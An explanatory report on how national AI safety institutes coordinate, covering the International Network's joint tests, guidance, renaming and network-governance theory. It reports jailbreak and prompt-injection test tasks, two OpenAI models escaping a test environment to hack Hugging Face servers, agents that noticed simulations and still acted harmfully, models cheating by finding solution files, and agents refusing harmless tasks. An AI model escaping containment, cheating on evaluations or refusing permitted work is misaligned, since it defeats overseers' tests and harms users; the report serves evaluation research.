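# Coordinating AI safety institutes: a lightweight network or a new central agency

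## What do AI safety institutes need to coordinate, and what kinds of body could do it?

An AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that tests advanced AI systems and advises on their risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and Japan set up a third in February 2024. Nine countries and the European Union are now represented by such bodies in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025.

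AI safety institutes are national, but many of the systems they test come from other countries. US developers released 59 notable AI models in 2025 and British developers released one, according to Stanford AI Index figures cited in *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article on US and Chinese AI policy in the Slovenian newspaper *Delo*. An institute in London, Seoul or Nairobi therefore depends on foreign companies for the systems it tests and on foreign colleagues for much of what it learns. Governments could manage that dependence through a loose network with a small office, a new international agency with its own powers, or one of several arrangements in between.

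### Three institutes compared

Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, compared the British, US and Japanese bodies and found that all three are technical government bodies, have a mandate for the safety of advanced AI rather than AI in general, and lack regulatory powers. Their work centres on evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. An evaluator might check whether a chatbot gives a novice real help with making a chemical weapon, or whether a model can break into a computer network unaided. The institutes also research testing methods, write guidelines for industry and government, and deal with companies and foreign counterparts.

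The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Leading companies voluntarily let its staff test models before release, which the institute has no legal power to require. Its main asset is competence. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, from the Centre for Future Generations, reports that some companies said they worked with the British institute because it did the best work. That evidence is anecdotal and dates from 2024.

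The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has the same voluntary design and much less money. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. By November 2026 the government had renamed the center the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, as MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports, and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that remained unreleased. Developers often hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can see the models' underlying capabilities, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

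The centre's position at home is weak. An Associated Press story, published in La Nación as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, put the centre's budget at $10 million a year (Delo gives $15 million), about an eighth of the British figure. In November 2026 the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Two anonymous former officials told the Associated Press that its staff now report informally to a White House office.

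Unlike the others, the EU AI Office is a regulator. It is part of the European Commission, and since 2 August 2026 it has enforced the EU's AI Act against the makers of general-purpose models. According to Christoph (2026), *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the office can demand documents and, if those do not suffice, evaluate the model itself, with access that may include source code. If it finds a breach or a serious risk, it can require fixes and, in the extreme case, make the company withdraw the model from the European market. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

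The Centre for Future Generations concluded in 2024 that the AI Office is not really a safety institute, partly because a body that enforces the law may find it harder to win companies' trust. The AI Office still represents the EU in the Network, so the Network's members differ in what they can compel and in what they can promise one another.

### Six tasks that cross borders

Institutes first need comparable test methods, because most of the other tasks depend on them. Two institutes can test the same model and get different scores. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends always keeping the scoring (criteria, rubrics, graders) the same. Prompts and settings are harder to standardize, because a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly and reveal little about what the second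 model could do. Evaluators who want each model's best performance must therefore accept some variation in prompts and settings.

*AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (MLex, 2026) reports the UK institute's July 2026 warning that estimates of a model's hacking ability depend on how much computing power the tester uses. A well-funded institute and a poorly funded one could presumably run the same test on the same model and disagree about the danger. The joint guidance also doesn't cover tests of safeguards or of AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with software tools, though members plan to cover agents next.

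Sharing results is hard because the details a colleague needs to check a finding can also do harm. The Canadian institute has argued for openness about methods combined with "selective disclosure". The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains this as withholding material such as chemical, biological or cyber test data and techniques for getting round safeguards. Tests also become less useful when they are widely distributed. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which built a chemistry test with the US centre, said in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that models "overfit" to such tests, meaning they learn the test and not the skill. An institute that shares its best questions with nine partners raises the chance of a leak that would spoil them.

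Incident alerts are warnings that one country sends others when an AI system fails badly or nearly does. In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, according to the Chinese business news service Yicai (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). A government can pass on only what companies tell it, and no US federal law requires them to report. An Atlantic Council commentary points out that existing reports use no common categories. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested a pilot scheme in October 2026, modelled on aviation's study of near misses, according to The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety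 cooperation*.

Mutual recognition, in which one government accepts another's test in place of its own, would spare companies and institutes a lot of repeated testing. But a bad result that leads to a conversation with the developer in London or Washington could support a fine in Brussels, where the company's lawyers would scrutinize it closely. The EU's code of practice for these models therefore requires evaluations that others can reproduce and that hold up outside the laboratory, but the Network's guidance does not cover how to interpret results.

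Access to unreleased models is hard to pool because companies grant it one government at a time. An agreement between a developer and the US centre does not give the Kenyan or Australian institute access. Each extra recipient adds a risk to trade secrets, and a model without its safeguards is itself dangerous. Some US testing takes place in classified settings, which foreign colleagues cannot simply join. The EU can legally request access and fine a company that refuses, but that power does not allow it to share the model with Japan's institute.

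The last task is verification, or checking that companies and states keep their commitments. In November 2026 six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising some independent testing, early warnings, and shutdown of systems that go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that it is not yet clear how the call will be enforced, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta have not signed. Verification also requires access to the text of the commitments. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had still not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September.

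These tasks require very different things of a coordinator. Agreeing on test methods takes meetings and patient drafting. Incident alerts require someone on duty and a secure line. Verification requires a right to inspect companies, which governments that value their sovereignty or their industry will be reluctant to grant.

### Four kinds of coordinating body

Legal basis, staff, funding and delegated powers are enough to describe most of the candidate bodies. States delegate a power when they hand a decision or task to a body that can then act without asking each of them. The table shows typical cases.

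| Kind of body | Legal basis | Staff | Money | Delegated powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral deal | An agreement between two governments or institutes, often non-binding | None of its own | Each side pays its own costs | None |
| Network run by its members | A joint statement | None of its own; members' officials share the work | Each member pays its own costs | None |
| Network with a small secretariat | A charter, or an arrangement with a host organisation | A few people to a few dozen | Voluntary contributions or the host's budget | Preparing agendas, drafting, chasing follow-up |
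| Treaty agency | A treaty that states ratify | Permanent, often in the hundreds or more | Obligatory contributions from members | Whatever the treaty grants, such as inspection |

Bilateral deals are the easiest to make. Britain has partnerships on AI testing with the United States and with Canada, and in September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. But linking every pair of ten members would take 45 separate deals, each with its own terms.

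In a network run by its members, institutes coordinate as a group instead of in pairs. Political scientists call this a transgovernmental network, meaning that specialised officials from different states cooperate regularly without a treaty body above them. The institutes' Network is one, and the UK has coordinated it since December 2025, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The coordinator is a member that does extra work for the others, close to what network researchers call a lead organisation.

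A secretariat is the staff who organise a body's meetings, papers and follow-up. It gives a network people who work for the whole group rather than for a single member. For example, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where central banks and bank supervisors agree on common standards, has a secretariat at the Bank for International Settlements.

A treaty agency, or central agency, is an international organisation with its own legal personality, budget and staff that carries out tasks states have given it. Legal personality means it can sign contracts and own property in its own name. The best-known example is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

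### Network or agency as a matter of degree

The features in the table's columns can vary independently, so a body need not match any of the four rows. For example, the British institute has more than 100 technical staff but no power to compel anyone. The EU's unit for evaluating the most advanced models can help force a product off the market, but it had 36 people when those powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Similarly, states could give an international secretariat of ten people one narrow power, such as sending out incident alerts without clearing each one with the members. Or they could sign a treaty for an agency of hundreds whose governing board must approve every step.

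Europe also shows that states can centralise one task and leave another with national bodies. The Commission alone fines the makers of general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most other AI systems (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Christoph thinks central enforcement avoids the fragmentation that has slowed Europe's data protection law, which 27 national authorities enforce. Member states have been slow with their part of the AI rules. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight had told the Commission which office would act as their contact point.

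But the AI Office's legal powers did not come with enough staff. Its two main units for this work employ 71 people, with about 40 more posts due in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Christoph cites a recommendation of at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030.

In September 2026, more than 30 countries signed a call for common standards and shared incident reporting that also raises the idea of a new international institution. Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, supports the standards and the reporting but doubts the institution. His model is the internet, where one organisation writes technical standards, regional registries manage the address numbers, and nobody has authority over the whole.

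A government choosing a point on this scale has to ask which arrangement is faster. The Atlantic Council commentary argues for networks because political agreement on grand schemes will be slow, and technical cooperation can start without it. But a body that is quick to set up may still be slow to act if ten governments must agree on each step.

The choice between a network and an agency also depends on which can secure compliance. Evaluators may adopt guidance on test methods because they find it useful, but usefulness may not be enough to get a reluctant company to report a break-in, or a reluctant government to press the company to report it.

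The possible arrangements also differ in how much control members keep. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says the US centre will "advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network. A government with that aim can accept a body that has no staff and makes no decisions of its own. Each post, guaranteed budget line and delegated task gives a coordinating body more autonomy, meaning the ability to act on its own preferences and not only on its members' instructions, so wary members have reason to look closely even at a small secretariat.

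## How does the institutes' own network work, and what has it produced?

The Network goes back to the Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science, which governments released at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. Ten institutes and government offices launched the Network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. They came from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the same ten are members today.

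The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) names four areas of work: research, testing, guidance and inclusion (sharing tools and information with countries at all levels of development). The paragraph on each area includes "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so members can decide for themselves what to share. Delegates also pledged $11 million for research on safeguards against non-consensual deepfakes and fraud, according to the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Celebrates the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). The money was not for running the Network.

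The Network had a shaky start. A week after its launch, Hersey (2024) asked in *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* whether doubts about the future of the US institute would hamper cooperation. The US institute survived under a new name and stayed in the Network. Members met again in Vancouver in July 2025 and San Diego in December 2025, planned a meeting at the AI Impact Summit in India in February 2026, and met in Seoul in July 2026. They held the San Diego and Seoul meetings alongside NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest machine learning conferences, which many of their researchers would probably have attended anyway.

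### Who does the work

The mission statement doesn't provide for a treaty, a secretariat, a budget or a voting rule. Member institutes do the work with their own staff, and whichever institute leads a project also does most of the organising. The US, British and Singaporean institutes led the first joint test. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second, and Singapore and Britain split the third. Singapore, a small member with no leading AI developer, has therefore done as much of the joint testing as any other member.

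The UK has been Network Coordinator since December 2025. The UK government said it would help shape efforts towards rigorous measurement of AI. The British institute (UK AISI) promised in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* to lead the work of turning the members' discussions into detailed guidance during 2026, and it did so by July. Neither announcement gives the coordinator's staff numbers, budget or powers over other members. UK AISI presumably pays for the work out of its £66 million a year, and a few people's time would be a small part of that. The institute describes the role as one for 2026, and nobody appears to have announced who will coordinate in 2027.

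The members have not published any rules for taking decisions either. In practice they publish the points that everyone accepts and list the rest as open questions. For example, they could not agree on how flexible report templates for outside evaluators should be, so they listed that as an open question. Members can also sit out a project without leaving the Network. The United States does not appear among the participants in the second and third joint tests, but it hosted the San Diego meeting a few months after the third. There are proposals for a permanent secretariat, but so far the members have run the Network without one.

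### The first joint test: one model, three scores

The institutes began with an easy exercise in October and November 2024, when the US, British and Singaporean teams ran the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on the same public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Anyone can download Llama, so the teams did not need a company's permission. They met weekly to compare notes. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that two of the benchmarks were probably saturated, meaning that good models already scored too high for the tests to distinguish between them. The teams used them anyway because they wanted to study the testing process.

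The three teams could compare their scores on two of the benchmarks. GSM8K consists of primary school maths problems. SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions the text does not answer, to see whether the model makes up an answer. Its F1 score combines precision P (how much of the model's answer is right) and recall R (how much of the right answer the model gave) as 2PR/(P+R).

| Institute | GSM8K, % correct | SQuAD2.0, F1 score | Prompting on SQuAD2.0 |
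|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2 (89.9 before correction) | 77.5 | Four worked examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8 | 73.3 | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4 | 82.7 | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

The gap on the maths problems was an error. When the teams shared their code and read one another's transcripts, they found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's answers and used different software to pick out the final number. If the limit cuts the model off before it finishes, or the software misses the final number, a problem the model can solve is marked wrong. After the teams aligned these settings, Singapore's score rose by more than six points.

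The gap on the reading test was harder to remove because nobody had made a mistake. The US team had spent more time tuning its prompts and scored almost ten points higher than the British team with the same model. Which score is right depends on whether the evaluator wants to know what the model does with ordinary instructions or what it can do with good ones. The teams discussed reporting a range of scores across different prompting strategies and writing down the method before testing.

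Only the US team ran a third benchmark, which covers fourteen languages. The model did much better in English than in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the team had given it worked examples only in English, and members thought native speakers could make the test fairer. Multilingual testing became the subject of the second exercise.

The first test showed that officials from three countries could find the cause of a discrepancy in a few weeks. They learned little from it about the risks of any model that mattered. The US and British institutes were also testing an Anthropic model together at the time, as Hersey noted, but not through the Network.

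### The second test: ten languages

Members published their first findings from the second exercise in February 2025. Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) lists Singapore, Japan and the UK as lead authors. The full report, *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), describes tests of two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu.

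The members wanted to know whether a model's safeguards still work in languages other than English. They produced more than 6,000 translations of about 700 English prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin runs on their own systems to check whether the computing set-up changed the results. A third model and people who knew the language then both judged every answer.

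Human annotators found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Vij and colleagues do not disclose which model is which, which makes the results less useful to anyone choosing between the two. The models did slightly worse in most languages than in English, but never by more than about 10 to 15 points. Safeguards against jailbreaking were the weakest. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers to jailbreaking prompts only about half the time. The testers were surprised that the models did worse on privacy in English than in other languages.

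The more useful finding for the institutes was that a model used to grade another model's answers disagreed with the human annotators on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages. The rate was 18.9% in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. Developers and evaluators increasingly grade models this way because it is cheap. The disagreements most often arose when the tested model gave a warning followed by harmful information, and the grader passed the answer because of the warning. For example, one prompt asked about running a DNA test on a lock of a named man's hair. The model mentioned legal considerations while explaining what the test required. The grader passed the answer, but the human annotator failed it.

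People in different countries may also judge the same answer differently for good reasons. Canada's institute, which handled Cantonese, assessed the answers from the perspective of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada and found that some prompts meant to catch malicious use no longer worked as tests in that setting. Better software can't remove such differences, so an institute that accepts a foreign result is also, to some extent, accepting foreign law and custom.

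Vij and colleagues call their findings indicative. They relied on a single run per language, and most languages had few annotators.

### The third test: agents

Members published the third exercise in July 2025, when they met in Vancouver. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* calls it the largest the Network had run. It tested AI agents rather than chatbots.

Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The full report, *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), covers two agents, two judging models and nine languages, with 156 tasks in each language. Some tasks were plainly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. In others the request was innocent, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send away private data. In a third group the request was careless, such as posting a set of tweets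 when one contained a password. All the tools were simulated, so no agent could do real damage.

The members shared the preparation. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks. Australia, Japan and Korea checked Singapore's annotations of the English results, and France tried a different instruction for the judging model. Korea varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, and found no significant effect on safety.

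One agent passed 46% of the tasks on average and the other 23%. The best result for any language was about 57%, whereas models had reached about 99% in parts of the second exercise. Agents may well be harder to make safe than chatbots, as Seah and colleagues suggest, but the figures are weaker evidence for this than they look because the two exercises used different models and tasks. In the careless-request group, an agent could also fail by using a tool wrongly or refusing a harmless job, so the pass rate reflects competence as well as safety. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks.

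The judging models did worse than before. They disagreed with people on about 23% and 28% of cases on average, and were usually too lenient. One recognised that an agent had begun a harmful task but still classed the result as an outright refusal. Some agents noticed that they were in a simulation, and in a few cases went ahead with a harmful action while warning against doing it in real life. This makes the tests hard to interpret, because an agent might behave differently when it believes the consequences are real.

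Britain led the second strand, on hacking. Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office ran the evaluations, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). They tested two open models on Cybench and Intercode, two public sets of hacking challenges. To avoid repeating the confusion of the first exercise, all three first ran the same baseline, with ten attempts per task. Each then varied different settings, while colleagues in other countries, including Canada, Kenya and Korea, read the transcripts.

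One model got worse as the temperature rose and the other hardly changed, so a single standard setting would have favoured one of them. The test computers had faults in 13 to 40% of the tasks that the agents failed, so the scores may understate what the models could do. Doubling the limit on how much text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (pieces of words), produced almost no more successes. The British institute cautioned that this might not hold for more capable models. A year later it warned that low-budget tests can understate hacking ability, so a rule based on the 2025 result would have misled people by 2026.

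### What the members agree on

The members' next product was a list. In February 2026 they published eight points of consensus on evaluation, which came largely out of the discussions in San Diego. Evaluators should:

- decide what an evaluation is for before running it
- be open enough about their methods for others to repeat the work
- match the effort put into prompting to the purpose of the test
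- check the quality of results even when money is short
- report each evaluation separately
- make the main findings understandable to non-specialists
- include estimates of uncertainty and try to reflect real conditions
- take account of different languages and cultures.

Few competent evaluators would object to any of these points. Two seem to come directly from the joint tests, the one on prompting from the first exercise and the one on languages from the second.

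The disagreements are in the five open questions. Should an evaluation start from a risk model, an account of how what it measures could lead to real harm? What should evaluators do first when time and money are short? Which findings should they withhold? How rigid should report templates be? How should they test a whole AI system, including its tools and user interface, instead of only the model inside it? The question about templates matters because a common form would let an official in Canberra compare a British report with a Korean one.

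Individual members then took up some of the questions under their own names. Canada's innovation department, ISED, published *What information should AI evaluators share?* as part of a series with posts from France, Singapore and the EU AI Office's safety unit. The French institute advised evaluators with few resources to ask first what decision their work will inform and which results would change that decision, and to start with light tests that show whether deeper ones are worthwhile. Singapore's post covers whole systems and recommends measuring how a system reached its result as well as the result itself. The AI Security Institute summarised these posts in July but did not present them as the Network's position. Separate posts are a sensible way for a consensus body to make progress on a contested question, because one member can publish an answer without the other nine signing it.

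### The best practice document

The network's members finished their first formal guidance in July 2026. *Best Practice* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) covers tests that software or another model scores automatically. It is intended for third-party evaluators, which are outside organisations that test models for businesses and governments.

Much of the advice is practical. Evaluators often adjust their prompts until a model does well. If they do this on the same questions they use for the final score, the score will be too high, because the prompts have been fitted to those questions. The guidance calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It suggests using two to five questions for early experiments, about 70 to 80% for tuning, and the remaining 20 to 30% for the final score only. The percentages are a rule of thumb, and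 having enough questions in each part matters more.

Other recommendations come directly from problems in the joint tests. Evaluators should check automated judges against human judgements on a sample, keep complete logs, record every setting, and begin with a small run to catch faults. They should also watch for models that cheat, for instance by looking up the answers online or finding a solution file left in the test environment. If a model remarks that it is being tested, the evaluator should report that alongside the score.

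The 2026 guidance is voluntary. It has no certification scheme, and member institutes have made no commitment to follow it. It covers automated tests, which the members chose because new evaluators are likely to run those first. It excludes tests of safeguards and of agents, although the members had run joint exercises on both. It also excludes studies of whether a model helps people do harm, and tests of a model's propensities, meaning how it tends to behave as opposed to what it can do. It leaves out the interpretation of test results too, although in 2024 the members had given this as their example of the guidance they hoped to share.

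It is too early to tell whether the document matters. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources summarised it for Australian evaluators on 24 July in *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), and the British and Singaporean institutes host the guidance or link to it. No evaluator or company appears to have announced that it follows the document. The British institute's evaluation tools have spread further. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AI safety non-profits around the world have adopted them. An evaluator who uses such a tool gets consistent logs without reading any guidance, which may be why the Network's document recommends two of them, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot.

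Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, counts the Network among the most tangible results of the AI summits, though most of the other results were declarations. Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, wants governments to link the Network's work to the UN's scientific panel on AI.

### Why the Network dropped "safety"

The members confirmed the name change in San Diego in December 2025. The official explanation was that the Network was focusing on measurement science to keep pace with the technology. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, found the word "re-focus" in a draft document and described the Network as the latest of several bodies to make the same change.

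Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, which UKTN's *AI safety institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025) interprets as a sign of its focus on national security. The Trump administration renamed the US institute later that year. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that in 2026 the US government also removed "safety" from the name of the consortium of companies and universities that advises on AI measurement. The consortium still has task groups on risks and on chemical and biological security, so it has kept some of its safety work under the new name.

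There is a good case that the new name describes the Network better. The teams in the first joint test already wrote that they were exploring questions of method, not looking for new safety results, and the next two exercises had the same aim. Judging by those three reports alone, "measurement, evaluation and science" is probably a fair description.

But the members' stated purpose has also changed, from understanding the risks of advanced AI and minimising harm in 2024 to building trust and supporting adoption in 2026. The second and third joint tests covered refusals, fraud and hacking, while the first guidance after the change of name is largely about measuring what models can do. Agreement on how to score tests is useful, but governments set up these institutes because they were worried about what testing might reveal.

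The third reading is that members gave up the word "safety" to keep the United States involved. The timing fits, since the US was absent from the two exercises that members published in 2025, then hosted the meeting that confirmed the new name, and in February 2026 NIST published its own account of the consensus points. According to that account, US participation serves to promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. The account does not contain the word "safety" or the Network's former name, and in it NIST credits the founding to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which was called the US AI Safety Institute at the time. NIST also noted that the consensus reflected much of the centre's work, including draft guidance on automated tests, which the July document builds on.

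American objections seem the most likely reason for the change of name, since the work itself did not require it, though no member appears to have said so publicly and Britain had its own grounds for preferring other words. The other members probably got something real in return, since most leading developers are American and the US centre supplied the draft on which the Network built its guidance. The loss is harder to measure because it consists of topics that members might otherwise have taken up, such as what should follow from a bad result.

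### Cooperation since August 2026

Since the Seoul meeting, much of the members' visible activity has taken place outside the Network. The Japanese and Korean institutes held their first joint technical workshop on 8 and 9 October, with 30 participants, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介*. The Korean side presented its work on attacking models that handle more than one type of input, such as images and text, a kind of testing that the Network's guidance leaves out.

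On 13 October Britain and Canada renewed their partnership. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) lists sharing information on the risks and capabilities of the most advanced models, and says that the two governments will explore coordinated evaluations and staff exchanges. In November Britain also agreed to share testing practice with Norway, which is not a member of the Network (Cabinet Office, *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*). Pairs of governments may find it easier to trust each other with sensitive findings. The Network's published work has used public benchmarks and mostly models that anyone can download, so its members have not yet had to show that ten governments can keep shared information confidential.

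The G7 is taking up the same questions as the Network. On 20 October its digital ministers agreed to consider common methods for assessing AI risks, and discussed rapid reporting of cyberattacks that involve advanced AI, according to Jiji Press' *G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety*. Canada, France, Japan, the UK and the US are members of the Network, while Germany and Italy take part only through the EU.

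Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the coordinating institute's early access to models, which depends on developers' goodwill, has been under threat. In October, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* in The Indian Express reported that the institute was testing the newest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, after reports that the White House had asked two American companies to hold theirs back.

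## How do networks coordinate national bodies without a chain of command?

The ten members of the Network have run three joint tests and agreed on written guidance, although none can give another orders. Scholars have tried to explain this kind of cooperation since the 1970s. In most of their explanations, officials use their own legal powers at home to carry out what they have worked out with foreign colleagues. Most AI safety institutes have few such powers, so the explanations need some adjustment to fit them.

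### Networks of officials, and networks that include companies

One of the two arrangements that writers on international cooperation call a "network" is the transgovernmental network, whose members are officials. Keohane and Nye (1974), in *Transgovernmental Relations and International Organizations*, objected to treating each state as a single unit, pointing to direct dealings between parts of different governments that cabinets do not control or closely guide. During the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98, for example, the US Federal Reserve and Treasury contacted their foreign counterparts to coordinate a cut in interest rates without relying on the State Department, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Governing Global Economy Through Government Networks* (2000).

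The legal scholar Anne-Marie Slaughter (1997) took the idea much further, arguing that the state was not disappearing but separating into courts, regulators, ministries and legislatures, each with its own ties to similar bodies abroad. Bank, securities and insurance supervisors had already set up standing committees with their foreign counterparts. Slaughter (2003) points out in *Global Government Networks, Global Information Agencies, and Disaggregated Democracy* that these committees had no treaty or legal personality. Critics saw them as shadowy groups of regulators whom voters could not hold accountable.

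A global public policy network is a loose alliance of governments, international organisations, companies and civil society groups working on one problem. In *Global Public Policy*, Reinicke (1997) observed that companies had organised themselves across borders while governments still worked within them. Reinicke thought a world government unrealistic and proposed that governments hand tasks to whoever could do them best, including businesses, labour and non-governmental organisations as well as the World Bank and similar bodies. Reinicke considered networks of officials necessary for this but not sufficient. Critics would object that the public interest suffers when the same institution also looks after private interests. Reinicke conceded that the limited national experience with such arrangements supported this objection, and recommended disclosure rules and stronger internal controls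 in companies.

The institutes' Network is transgovernmental. Its members are government bodies, and no company or charity has a seat, although companies decide which unreleased models most members can see. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is closer to Reinicke's idea because companies signed it alongside governments.

The Network fits Keohane and Nye's definition more loosely, because cabinets have guided the institutes quite closely. Governments announced the plan for the Network at a summit, and staff of the US centre reportedly answer to a White House office. Slaughter's 2003 article distinguishes networks that form inside international organisations, networks that work under an agreement between governments' executives, and networks that agencies start by themselves. The institutes' Network is of the second kind. Its officials can settle a question about prompts among themselves,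 but they probably could not have kept the word "safety" in the Network's name if a member government had wanted it removed.

### What the UN project on global public policy networks found

The main study of Reinicke's kind of network is *Critical Choices* (Reinicke, Deng and colleagues, 2000), which came out of a United Nations project that he directed. It drew on case studies ranging from the campaign to ban landmines to efforts against malaria, and examined what such networks do and how the UN should use them. Reinicke and colleagues found that networks put neglected issues on the agenda, negotiate standards, gather and spread knowledge, create markets where none exist, help to carry out treaties, and give more people a part in decisions. Few networks would do all six. The institutes' Network mostly works on standards and knowledge.

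*Critical Choices* (2000), the Carnegie Endowment's summary of a July 2000 presentation of the book, reports fairly modest advice on management. Jan Martin Witte called networks complicated and time-intensive, and said they were no universal solution. Someone has to provide leadership at the start. Managers then have to balance consultation against results and keep the structure informal, because a network with too much formal structure becomes more focused on process than on results.

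*Critical Choices* concludes by acknowledging that it "barely skimmed the surface" of how these networks work. It treats the weak position of developing countries and local institutions as a serious flaw, and argues that networks will be neither legitimate nor able to carry out their policies until it is fixed. It also calls for the UN to bring networks together and support them, but warns that international organisations often prefer a top-down approach that could stifle a young network. It suggests that, for the time being, it might be best to keep networks outside such organisations. This conclusion is awkward for a UN project, which probably makes it more credible.

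Two years later, *Shaping Globalization* (Benner, Reinicke and Witte, 2002), by three of the same authors, described the limits more specifically. Each extra participant makes agreement harder to reach, but leaving people out makes a network less legitimate. The need for consensus gives even the smallest member a veto and can reduce the outcome to the lowest common denominator. Networks can also become closed to outsiders and overly bureaucratic. Benner, Reinicke and Witte wrote that there was little systematic knowledge of these networks, mostly because they were so new.

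In 1997 the World Bank and the International Conservation Union brought governments, builders and opponents of dams together to end a long deadlock. The resulting World Commission on Dams had 12 members, and a forum of 50 others reviewed its work. It studied 125 dams, published standards for future projects in November 2000 and dissolved itself the following April. The World Bank announced that it would not treat the standards as binding on its own loans. Witte, Benner and Reinicke (2003), in *Global Public Policy Networks*, still called the commission's work a success so far and argued that the Bank could not in practice ignore the standards. They had helped to promote such networks, and their verdict seems generous. The commission got bitter opponents to agree on a text in about two and a half years, which is impressive, but the Bank had helped to start the process and did not commit itself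 to following the result.

### How contact between officials becomes common practice

Officials, unlike a commission of that kind, can put an agreement into effect themselves. *A New World Order* (Slaughter, 2004) builds its account of transgovernmental networks on this point. Inside the network, members have only soft power, so they can persuade, set the agenda or offer an example, but they cannot command. At home they can issue rules, bring cases and impose fines. The network gets results when its members persuade one another to use these domestic powers in similar ways.

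Coordination starts with people who meet often enough to trust one another. Streck's handbook chapter on environmental policy, *Governments and Policy Networks*, describes different sorts of network as voluntary and informal, with members relying on trust because they have no enforceable obligations. In the Network's first joint test, Singapore corrected its maths score after the US and British teams had seen its code. An institute that lets others find its mistakes and comes to no harm has a reason to show its work again. Slaughter expects conflict to help as well, because members who argue and go on working together get used to compromise.

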